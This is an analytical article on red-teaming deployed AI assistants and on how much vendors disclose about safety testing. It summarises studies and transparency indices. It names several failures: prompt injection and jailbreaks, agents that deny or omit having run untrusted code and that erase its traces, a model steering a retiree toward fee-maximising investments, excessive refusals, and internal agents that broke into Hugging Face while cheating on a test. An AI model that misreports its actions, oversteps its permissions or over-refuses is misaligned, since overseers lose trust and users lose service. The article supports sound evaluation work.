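# Red-team testing of deployed AI assistants and the publication of its results

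## What red-teaming can show about an AI assistant's limits

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it break its rules. An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language and increasingly acts for them. Its testers use conversations or planted documents to try to make it say, reveal or do something it should not. Government institutes, academics and independent security researchers run these tests, as do the companies that train the underlying models (developers) and the businesses that offer assistants to their customers (deployers). The results bear on whether a shop, bank or hospital can give an assistant a task and rely on it to stay within set limits.

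### Four kinds of boundary

A behavioural boundary is a limit on what a deployed assistant may say, reveal or do. The developer sets some boundaries for everyone, such as a ban on help with weapons. The deployer adds others in a deployment policy, the written rules that a business gives its assistant.

Some boundaries concern topics and content. A bank's assistant, for example, should not write malicious code or give medical advice. Others protect private data, and these can hold against one request and fail against the next. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week laboratory exercise in which an agent managing a mailbox refused a stranger's request for a Social Security number, then disclosed the number along with bank and medical details when it forwarded a whole email. A third kind covers actions and permissions, such as which records the assistant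 may change, how much money it may move, and whose approval it needs first.

The fourth kind covers promises made on a company's behalf. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement refund he was not entitled to, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the statement. In a podcast, Scale AI, a company that tests AI applications for businesses, attributes the error to hallucination, a confident statement with no basis in fact. An assistant can thus cross this boundary without an attacker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an account of a large public red-teaming competition, uses slightly different categories. Three cover confidentiality, prohibited content and prohibited actions, and the fourth is "conflicting objectives", in which an assistant adopts a goal that overrides its safety rules. None is specifically for promises.

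For a deployed assistant, "reasoning boundary" means the limits it keeps to as it works through a request. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (2024) and *RBF++* (2025) instead use the phrase for the hardest problems a model can solve with acceptable accuracy.

### Model, agent and deployment

A tester can target any of three layers in a retailer's chatbot. The model takes in text and produces text. The agent adds what the model needs to act: memory, standing instructions, and tools such as a refund function or a search of order records. The deployment is one business's use of that agent, with its own policy, customer data, permission limits, and filters.

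Safety evidence about agents themselves is scarce. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and anyone choosing among the other 26 has to infer an agent's safety from tests of its underlying model.

A model's refusal in text is weak evidence that it will also refuse to act, because developers train and test refusal mostly on text. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models of early 2026 mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and pressed them for data that the rules put off limits. They scored text and tool calls separately. Every model sometimes refused in text while making the forbidden call in the same run. There were still 219 such cases when the standing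 instructions told the model to verify authorisation first.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, posed each harmful request in plain chat and again with tools available. They counted how many of the requests that a model refused in chat produced an unsafe tool call, so the model's general readiness to refuse could not distort the measured gap between the two settings. Across five models whose weights anyone can download, the share ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B. One weakness is that the prompts with tools also named the tools, which may itself invite a call. Cartagena and Teixeira tested prompts with and without named tools and found a significant difference for only one of their six models.

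*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same effect in models that handle images, including proprietary ones, so it is not limited to small open models. The paper offers a partial explanation, which is that the original harmful request becomes less prominent in what the model is processing as tool results accumulate. Repeating that request just before the final answer recovered some of the lost refusals. Gupta and colleagues measured an internal signal associated with refusal and found that it was weaker in four of their five models when tools were present. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping tool use altogether, so the cause is still only partly understood.

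Results also depend on the deployer's instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira changed only a few sentences at the end of the standing instructions, the sort of edit any deployer might make. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73 percent of runs when reminded to check authorisation, but in 16 percent when encouraged to use its tools freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the least of the six models, falling from 95 to 74 percent. Much of Claude's lead came from not calling tools at all, so a business whose product depends on tool use could not count on it. Among runs under neutral instructions in which a model called at least one tool, the share without forbidden calls was between 11 and 24 percent for all six models.

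A deployment can also be safer than the model inside it. When Cartagena and Teixeira placed fixed rules outside the model to block forbidden calls, leaks of personal data fell for all six models, although the models attempted the calls about as often as before. A model's test result may not predict how much harm it does in a shop, because that also depends on whether the shop's payment system enforces a hard limit.

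### A refund rule as a test

A hypothetical retailer might let its assistant refund up to $100 without a human's approval. A red-teamer would first turn this rule into an attacker's goal with a yes-or-no criterion: obtaining a refund of more than $100 for which no employee has recorded an approval. Writing the criterion can expose a fault in the policy before testing starts. If the policy doesn't say whether the limit applies to each refund or to each order, it is unclear whether the assistant may issue three $60 refunds on one order, for a total of $180.

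The tester then opens a conversation as a customer with a $240 order and asks for a refund. The assistant replies that it needs approval, and the tester persists, perhaps by falsely claiming authority. This is a direct prompt injection, an attack that the user types into the conversation. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, and the customer may be innocent. A retailer whose assistant reads incoming email needs to test for both. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones.

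Afterwards the tester checks the action log for a completed refund above $100 with no prior approval. The system logs each tool call there with its amount, order number and time.

| Assistant's reply | Action log | Verdict on the $100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the refund | No refund | Held |
| Declines the refund | $240 refund, no approval | Broken |
| Confirms a $240 refund | No refund | Held, but the assistant has made a false promise |
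| Confirms a $240 refund | $240 refund, no approval | Broken |

The verdict in the last column doesn't depend on the assistant's reply, and it wouldn't depend on the assistant's account of its reasoning either. Cartagena and Teixeira used a rough keyword classifier to sort the 254 unsafe runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It classified 222 of them as runs in which the model recognised the attack in its written reasoning but still made the forbidden call. A tester who graded the reasoning would have passed many of those runs.

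Agents' reports of what they have done are no more dependable. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 15 models carry out a routine data task in a folder that contained untrusted code. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those 62 the agent's final report left out the security problem. In three reports the agent denied that the code had run, though independent logs recorded 19 executions in one of those trials. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when an agent claimed to have deleted a secret and its owner found the email still in the mailbox.

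Checking only the final state can also mislead. In ten of Yang and colleagues' trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the trace that the code had left. In another, the code never ran, but the agent wrote its own report where the trace would have been. The researchers could tell these cases apart because a monitor outside the agent's environment kept the full history of changes. The equivalent for the retailer is the individual entries in the payment system's own ledger, because a refund that someone later reverses leaves the closing balance unchanged.

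Testers cannot detect every kind of boundary violation from a log of actions. A person or a second model has to read the transcript to judge whether a reply gave forbidden advice or committed the retailer to something. Leaks of private data are easier to detect because testers can plant made-up records and search the replies for them, as Cartagena and Teixeira did.

Repeating the test many times gives an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks counted. Six over-limit refunds in 200 conversations is a rate of 3 percent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that such rates often cannot support a claim that one system is safer than another. Each rate depends on how the testers defined success, which harmful goals they chose and the conditions they worked under. It also depends on the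 judge that decides whether each attack succeeded, which often applies the definition poorly. The retailer would get a different rate by counting single messages instead of whole conversations.

### What the tester can reach

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists which version testers receive as one of the main decisions in planning a campaign. The significance of an attack can depend on whether testers used an ordinary account, a programming interface or a special version with its safeguards off.

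A tester with an ordinary account reaches the product that customers use, with its hidden instructions and filters in place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, see two drawbacks in testing only the commercial product. Usage limits may keep testers from gathering enough results for statistical confidence, and guardrails can conceal what the model is capable of. Concealment matters for their subject, dangerous capabilities, but someone testing a retailer's refund limit is testing the guardrails too. A greater handicap in that case is that an outside tester cannot read the retailer's log and has to wait to see whether the money arrives.

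A programming interface, or API, lets software send requests to the model in bulk. This is far quicker than testing through the chatbot interface, but it reaches a different system. Researchers can imitate some of a chatbot's settings through the API but cannot fully reproduce the consumer product (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026). In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interfaces between March and May 2026. API scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher, and the two rankings of the seven systems matched only moderately (a mean correlation of 0.52). Adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions barely changed the accuracy gap.

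Wang and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge, bias and flattery rather than attacks, and could not confirm that both routes served the same version of each model. Their figures don't measure how much easier or harder an attack would be through the API. They do show that a result applies to the route the tester used and may not hold for another. The difference is greater in the retailer's case, because the developer's API offers the bare model without the refund tool or the $100 rule.

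A developer can also give chosen testers a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. Charnock and colleagues explain that this access helps testers tell whether a model is refusing or lacks the ability, and estimate how much protection the filters add. A harmful result from such a version shows what the safeguards have to block, but not that a customer could get the same result. Some testers also examine the model's internal workings, which can reveal failures that conversation alone misses but carries a greater risk of leaking the developer's secrets.

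### One success and many failures

Shapira and colleagues write that a single concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, while demonstrating robustness takes extensive positive evidence. If one of 200 conversations leaves an unapproved $240 refund in the ledger, the retailer's limit can be broken. This conclusion depends on correctly identifying the violation. Cartagena and Teixeira's automatic rules flagged 3.8 percent of legitimate requests as violations, so testers should confirm a hit before announcing it. They also need to repeat a successful attempt to measure how often it works.

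Failed attacks show only that particular testers, with their skill, time and access, could not easily break one version of the assistant. Charnock and colleagues note that querying a model cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, so the outcome depends on which techniques the testers try. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the success rate for that mix of conversations is below about 1 percent. But an attacker looks for whatever works instead of drawing at random from that mix, and can keep looking after the testers' contract ends. The assistant also needs to be tested again if its model or instructions change.

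An assistant can also pass a red-team test by doing very little. Command R 7B made few unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used its tools on 40 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. An assistant that refused every refund would withstand any attack on the $100 limit but would be useless to customers with valid claims. Scale AI describes clients who restrict their assistants too heavily after red-teaming and then need help loosening the restrictions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends red-teaming as part of a wider programme of testing and evaluation, which for the retailer would include many ordinary requests, such as a customer asking for a $40 refund.

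## How much vendors disclose about safety testing

A retailer choosing an AI assistant depends largely on the vendor to learn how the assistant held up under red-teaming. Two academic surveys count what vendors publish. The AI Agent Index covers finished agents, which are close to what a retailer would buy, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies that train the underlying models.

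### How the AI Agent Index works

Staufer and colleagues wanted to document a small number of important agents in depth. They used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents and found 95 candidates. They then compared the list with existing directories and consulted two experts on Chinese products.

The index included only agents that could pursue broad goals with little supervision and handle loosely worded instructions. In practice, an agent needed write access to a computer and the ability to make at least three tool calls on its own. It also needed some sign of impact, such as at least 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and it had to be a general-purpose product usable without software engineering skills.

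The general-purpose rule excludes agents built for one field, such as legal analysis. It would also exclude an assistant that a shop has set up to answer its own customers, but platforms for building such assistants do qualify. Of the 30 agents in the index, 13 are enterprise products of this kind, including Salesforce's Agentforce and HubSpot's Breeze, 12 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, and five are browser agents, which mostly click and type on web pages for the user.

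The researchers recorded 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 entries in all. The fields cover the product, the company behind it, and the agent's technical capabilities, autonomy, interactions with other systems, and safety. Seven of the researchers filled in the entries, each covering the same fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used only public information, such as documentation, websites and product demonstrations, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. They generally did not count tests of an underlying model as tests of the agent.

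On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. In those four weeks, which included the year-end holidays, 23 percent of the companies replied in some form. They gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so most entries rest on what the researchers found themselves.

### What the vendors publish

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. The four agents with safety evaluations of their own are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Each has an agent-specific system card, which is a developer's report on testing and risks. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, nine of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose no safety evaluation of their own.

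Other kinds of disclosure are more common. Eighteen agents have a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or a programme that explains how to report them. Fifteen refer to a general AI safety framework, and nine have published scores on capability tests. None of these shows a buyer how the agent behaved under attack. A vendor can run a bug bounty without publishing any of the flaws people report.

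Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), the risks evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. With 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, of which 135 are empty. The safety fields make up 18 percent of the index but 59 percent of its empty entries.

The table gives the breakdown from the revised paper, which Staufer and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026. The last column gives the earlier percentages from the University of Cambridge's announcement of 20 February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

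| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries | Empty | Share empty | Share announced in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% | 63% |
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 64% |
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 43% |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 | 56% | not given |

Vendors' disclosures have the most gaps for enterprise products, the kind a retailer is most likely to build on. Vendors of these products tend to treat safety as compliance and data security, and to leave guardrails to the customer. For seven of the 13 products, the vendor describes guardrails that a customer can set up but no sandboxing or other containment.

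Disclosure varies far more between individual agents than between the three groups. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi each had information in one. All four agent-specific system cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the models their agents use.

The total of 135 is only a rough measure of missing safety tests. One of the eight fields records benchmark scores, which may measure only capability. Another records known incidents, and a blank there can mean that no incidents have occurred. The separate counts for internal results and third-party testing are more useful for finding red-team evidence.

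### Certificates, unpublished tests and published results

HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, lets businesses create AI agents, called Breeze agents, by filling in templates. It publishes a good deal about its compliance with SOC 2, an audit standard for the security of customer data, and with the European and American privacy laws GDPR and HIPAA. These mainly concern how a company handles information, so a vendor could satisfy all of them and still sell an assistant that gives an unapproved refund to a customer who keeps asking.

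HubSpot also discloses that a security firm, PacketLabs, carried out a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. Staufer and colleagues could not find the test's method or results. Without them, a buyer cannot tell whether the testers tried to manipulate the agent through conversation or only attacked the software around it. The buyer also cannot tell how many attempts succeeded or whether HubSpot fixed any flaws.

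Publishing the results would help, but it would not establish how safe a particular shop's agent is. HubSpot controls the platform, while the shop chooses the agent's permissions and decides when a person must approve an action. Breeze prompts for approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can work in the background without approval. A test of HubSpot's default settings might miss a fault that the shop introduced.

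Perplexity, an AI search company, has published even less safety testing of its browser agent, Comet. Comet carries out tasks without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive actions such as checkout. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no benchmark results. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but has not documented how it evaluated Comet's own safety or what it found.

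Much of the public evidence about Comet's weaknesses comes from outsiders. In 2025 security researchers reported several prompt-injection flaws, including indirect attacks through web pages and attacks that extracted data from connected services. These reports establish that the flaws existed, but a buyer cannot learn from them how often Comet resists similar attacks or whether a later version does better, which a systematic evaluation could show.

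OpenAI, by contrast, published results for ChatGPT Agent as a product. Its system card covers attempts to get around the agent's restrictions, along with false statements, cyber capabilities and other risks. OpenAI chose what to test and what to publish, so the card is not independent evidence. Readers can still see what OpenAI tested and question the method, which they cannot do with HubSpot's penetration test.

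### Counts that disagree

The February announcement reported 198 empty entries out of 1,350, and the revised paper reports 227. The number of agents with known incidents or reported security concerns also rose, from five to eight. The main findings on internal results, third-party testing and system cards stayed the same.

Corrections from vendors would normally fill blanks, so the increase to 227 probably reflects reclassification by the researchers. The February figure of 64 percent for browser agents probably came from a different set of fields or agents, because no whole number of blanks out of 40 rounds to that percentage. The later figures are better to cite, and they show more safety information missing for enterprise agents than for browser agents.

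The figures for third-party testing are harder to reconcile. Staufer and colleagues report no information for 23 agents, which leaves seven with some, but they write that such testing is documented for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. In their sample entry for Claude Code, which the index lists separately from Claude, the third-party testing field cites a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, reported in the system card for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model.

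The researchers probably counted a brief mention as information but reserved "documented" for fuller accounts. HubSpot's penetration test may have been a brief mention. The sample entry suggests that the researchers did not apply this distinction entirely consistently. It is safest to say that 23 agents have no public information about third-party tests and that at most seven have any. Even a test by an outside party may not be independent, because the vendor can still control what it publishes.

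The paper's count of system cards also varies. It is four in most places, but the case study of ChatGPT Agent describes it as one of only two agents with a dedicated card, alongside Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The counts may differ because of whether they include sections in a model's system card. Claude Code's entry, for example, cites a section on agent misuse in the Opus 4.5 card.

### What an empty field can mean

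A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss internal evaluations. A vendor might also share results privately with large customers, and these would not appear in a survey of public documents.

Staufer and colleagues opened accounts and looked at interfaces where they could, but they did not attack any agent or run any benchmark, so their index cannot show that Claude Code resists manipulation better than Manus. A completed field can also contain evidence of misuse. One of Claude Code's eight completed safety fields records a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI.

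The selection criteria favour prominent products, so smaller vendors may disclose more or less than these 30 do. The researchers read documentation in English and Mandarin and may have missed material in other languages. They found a safety framework for only one of the five Chinese agents, but add that the companies may have unpublished practices.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. The total score is a poor guide to how much a company publishes about safety tests, because many of the indicators, such as those for training data and energy use, have little to do with red-teaming.

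The drop of 17 points is also hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. The decline in cooperation is clearer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

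The individual indicators on testing are more informative than the total.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk evaluations done before release, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk evaluations | 1 |
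| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |

The row on how well safeguards work is closest to what a red-team test measures. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met its criterion, and outsiders cannot fully repeat any of their tests because the code and prompts are not public. The gap between capability and risk results resembles the one in the AI Agent Index, where developers have published benchmark scores for nine agents and internal safety results for five. The two surveys cover some of the same companies, so their findings are not entirely independent.

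A developer that discloses a great deal about its models may disclose less about its agents. IBM received 95 points for its Granite 3.3 model, the highest score in the index's three editions. Its enterprise agent, watsonx Orchestrate, is not among the four agents with an agent-specific system card. A retailer considering that agent could learn a great deal about how IBM built Granite, but would have no published evaluation of the agent itself.

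The two surveys can also differ on the same company. The AI Agent Index gives Claude Code a "yes" for bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure, while Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic no point for an AI bug bounty. Their indicator requires a public reward programme that covers the model itself, whereas the AI Agent Index also counts programmes for reporting flaws without a reward. The surveys collected their information at different times, which may explain part of the difference. The Index's count of 18 agents with some such programme is not a count of vendors that pay people to find flaws in their AI.

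A company's score depends partly on how much it takes part in the scoring. After Wan and colleagues sent out their initial scores, companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. The AI Agent Index received far less help from vendors. Vendors might fill some of its 135 blanks by pointing to existing documents or releasing new ones.

Neither project appears to have published a newer edition by early October 2026. The revised AI Agent Index paper kept its cutoff of 31 December 2025, although the website still accepts corrections. Wan and colleagues scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. A buyer has to check the vendor's current documents for any agent released in 2026.

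## Tests run or commissioned by the developers

Developers can test a model months before its release, with any safeguard switched off, while outsiders can do so only if invited. Developers publish their results mainly in system cards, although most agents have no system card of their own.

### What a published figure contains

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's trained refusals, and the tests used such prompts to request help with hacking that OpenAI forbids.

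Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests, and Sol failed to refuse 41 percent. These are not attack success rates. They could overstate attackers' success, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker, or understate it, because models sometimes refuse in text while making the forbidden tool call.

OpenAI reports the two rates but not the number of requests tested. With 200 independent requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's score would be roughly 87 to 95 percent. With 2,000, it would be about 90 to 93 percent. Astra is far ahead of Sol in either case, but anyone comparing it with a rival that scored 88 percent would need to know the number of requests and how many were variations on one trick, because near-copies add little information.

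The figure covers only part of Astra's protection. OpenAI attributes it to work on the model itself, and separately monitors for cyber abuse. Astra also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so two testers could make the same attack and get different results if only one of them has a higher-risk account.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI claims that the model resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, including over long exchanges. It cites offline tests and a programme in which staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks and OpenAI fixes them. The fixes make any score harder to interpret, because if a test set includes attacks that the developer has already fixed, the score can rise without new attacks becoming any harder to find.

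Other developers report different kinds of results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes Gray Swan's benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's experts rated the severity of harmful outputs that outside testers had collected, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Severity ratings cannot be converted into refusal rates.

### Why figures from different cards usually cannot be ranked

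If another developer announced a 95 percent refusal rate on its own cyber tests, its model might be safer than Astra, or its tests might be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues' objection to comparing attack success rates therefore applies to refusal rates too.

Tests also differ in how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which can be adjusted in recent models. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment, which covers most usage, and capability tests at the highest. Its safety results would not be directly comparable with those of a rival that ran its safety tests at the highest setting.

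With agents, another difference is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and keeps track of a task. In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI notes that the harness can change how a system uses tools and recovers from mistakes. The company wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test setup was meant to support.

A fair ranking of two companies' models would require one tester to run the same attacks on both under the same settings. OpenAI and Anthropic came fairly close to this in 2025, but still declined to rank the models precisely.

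### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its in-house tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that summer. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

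The testers used public APIs, so the results apply to the models, not to ChatGPT or Claude Code. Each company also relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that they would not block the other company's tests.

Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4. The auditor played the user and wrote the standing instructions, starting from 250 seed prompts. Opus 4 then graded the transcripts, most of which did not identify the model being tested. The scores for cooperation with misuse are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

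Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more often than the researchers expected when the standing instructions encouraged it, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but usually resisted longer. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. All the models except o3 also showed some sycophancy, agreeing with or praising the user too readily.

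In one transcript, which resembles a situation a business might face, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 for a portfolio for a 68-year-old retired widow who worried about volatility. The model proposed risky investments that would have roughly tripled the fee income from her account. The harmful instruction came from the adviser, and the client would have borne the loss.

The same tests measured excessive caution. Opus 4, acting as judge, gave high scores for inappropriate refusal to about 4 percent of o3's transcripts and less than 1 percent of Sonnet 4's. The tests used extreme scenarios, so these rates don't show how often either model would refuse an ordinary customer.

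OpenAI's tests included fixed sets of attacks. In one, the testers hid a password in the model's standing instructions and tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. OpenAI also describes a failure from this group of tests, in which Opus 4's reasoning identified the attack and concluded that the reply should be empty, but the reply contained the password. As with the tool calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's study, correct reasoning did not guarantee correct behaviour.

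The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following standing instructions when a user pressed them to do otherwise. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions, which avoided false statements but would make an assistant much less useful.

A more detailed ranking would be unreliable. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In another, Claude did better with reasoning off than on. OpenAI left reasoning on for most of its Claude tests, while Anthropic switched extended reasoning off for its own tests, so the two reports often describe the same models under different settings.

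The attacks favoured some models over others. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's human red-teamers developed their conversations against particular models, and OpenAI replayed the messages to Claude. The messages were therefore not adapted to Claude's replies or aimed at weaknesses peculiar to it. Anthropic's absolute scores depended on a fairly arbitrary choice of seed prompts. Bowman and colleagues still considered clear differences between models informative, so the contrast between GPT-4.1 and o3 on misuse deserves more weight than any narrow gap.

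Anthropic and OpenAI each designed the tests of the other's models and wrote the report on them, which is unusual for testing by invitation. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. The two companies were commercial rivals, and earlier in the month of publication Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and could say it improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found.

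### The terms of invited testing

Developers more often invite specialist organisations to test their systems. OpenAI's stated aims in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include checking its safety claims and guarding against blind spots. How well outside testers can do either depends on the terms on which they work.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded the terms of external testing for models from eight companies, partly from the companies' own answers to a survey. It found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table gives the terms for the other five companies.

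| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Control of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots | Not recorded | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks | Pre-release findings need approval; tests of the released model do not |
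| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Preview version, filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff rate the outputs and write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not recorded | Testers may publish without approval after release |

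The scope varied by tester. For GPT-5, SecureBio tested biological risks, while the non-profit METR looked at sabotage and the automation of AI research. Gray Swan's platform tested prompt injection, the subject most relevant to a retailer. Google paid its testers for their time and let them choose their own methods within four areas, including cybersecurity and societal risk.

Two or three weeks gives testers little time to learn a new system and then attack it. Testers who run out of time report fewer flaws, which favours the company. Usage limits can have a similar effect. Google and xAI capped testers' queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers, while Z.ai set no cap.

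The version tested matters because a developer can keep changing a model until its release. OpenAI gave testers early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates. xAI stated that it released the same version that had gone through the last round of safety tests. OpenAI had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff by the time outside testers finished. The testers' findings could still influence the public release but came too late to prevent harm from this internal use.

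OpenAI's strictest terms concerned publication. Testers worked under a confidentiality agreement before release, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into the system card, although it showed testers its summaries so that they could check the facts. METR also published its full report on GPT-5 separately. A buyer who finds only the developer's summary should look for the tester's own version.

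Developers also invite government institutes to test their models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. The UK institute also tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions. It varied key features of the test scenarios to see which ones affected the model's behaviour.

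CAISI's early access to OpenAI's models follows a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made when the body was still called the US AI Safety Institute, The Decoder reported. A government body doesn't need a developer's fees, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. It also focuses on national priorities such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a test that found no problems would reveal little about how an assistant handles refunds or customer records.

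### The September 2026 pledges

Most outside evaluators tested models shortly before their public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A test of the finished model could not have caught the break-in.

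In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with "employee-like access", and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies later signed a White House accord that included a weaker promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledges and the accord were voluntary, unlike the audits that some laws require.

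OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was to give the company time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. Waiting protects users from attackers who would exploit a published flaw, but without a firm deadline it can also delay bad news.

The negotiations were then largely about who would control publication. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

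### What Anthropic did

Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the withheld information.

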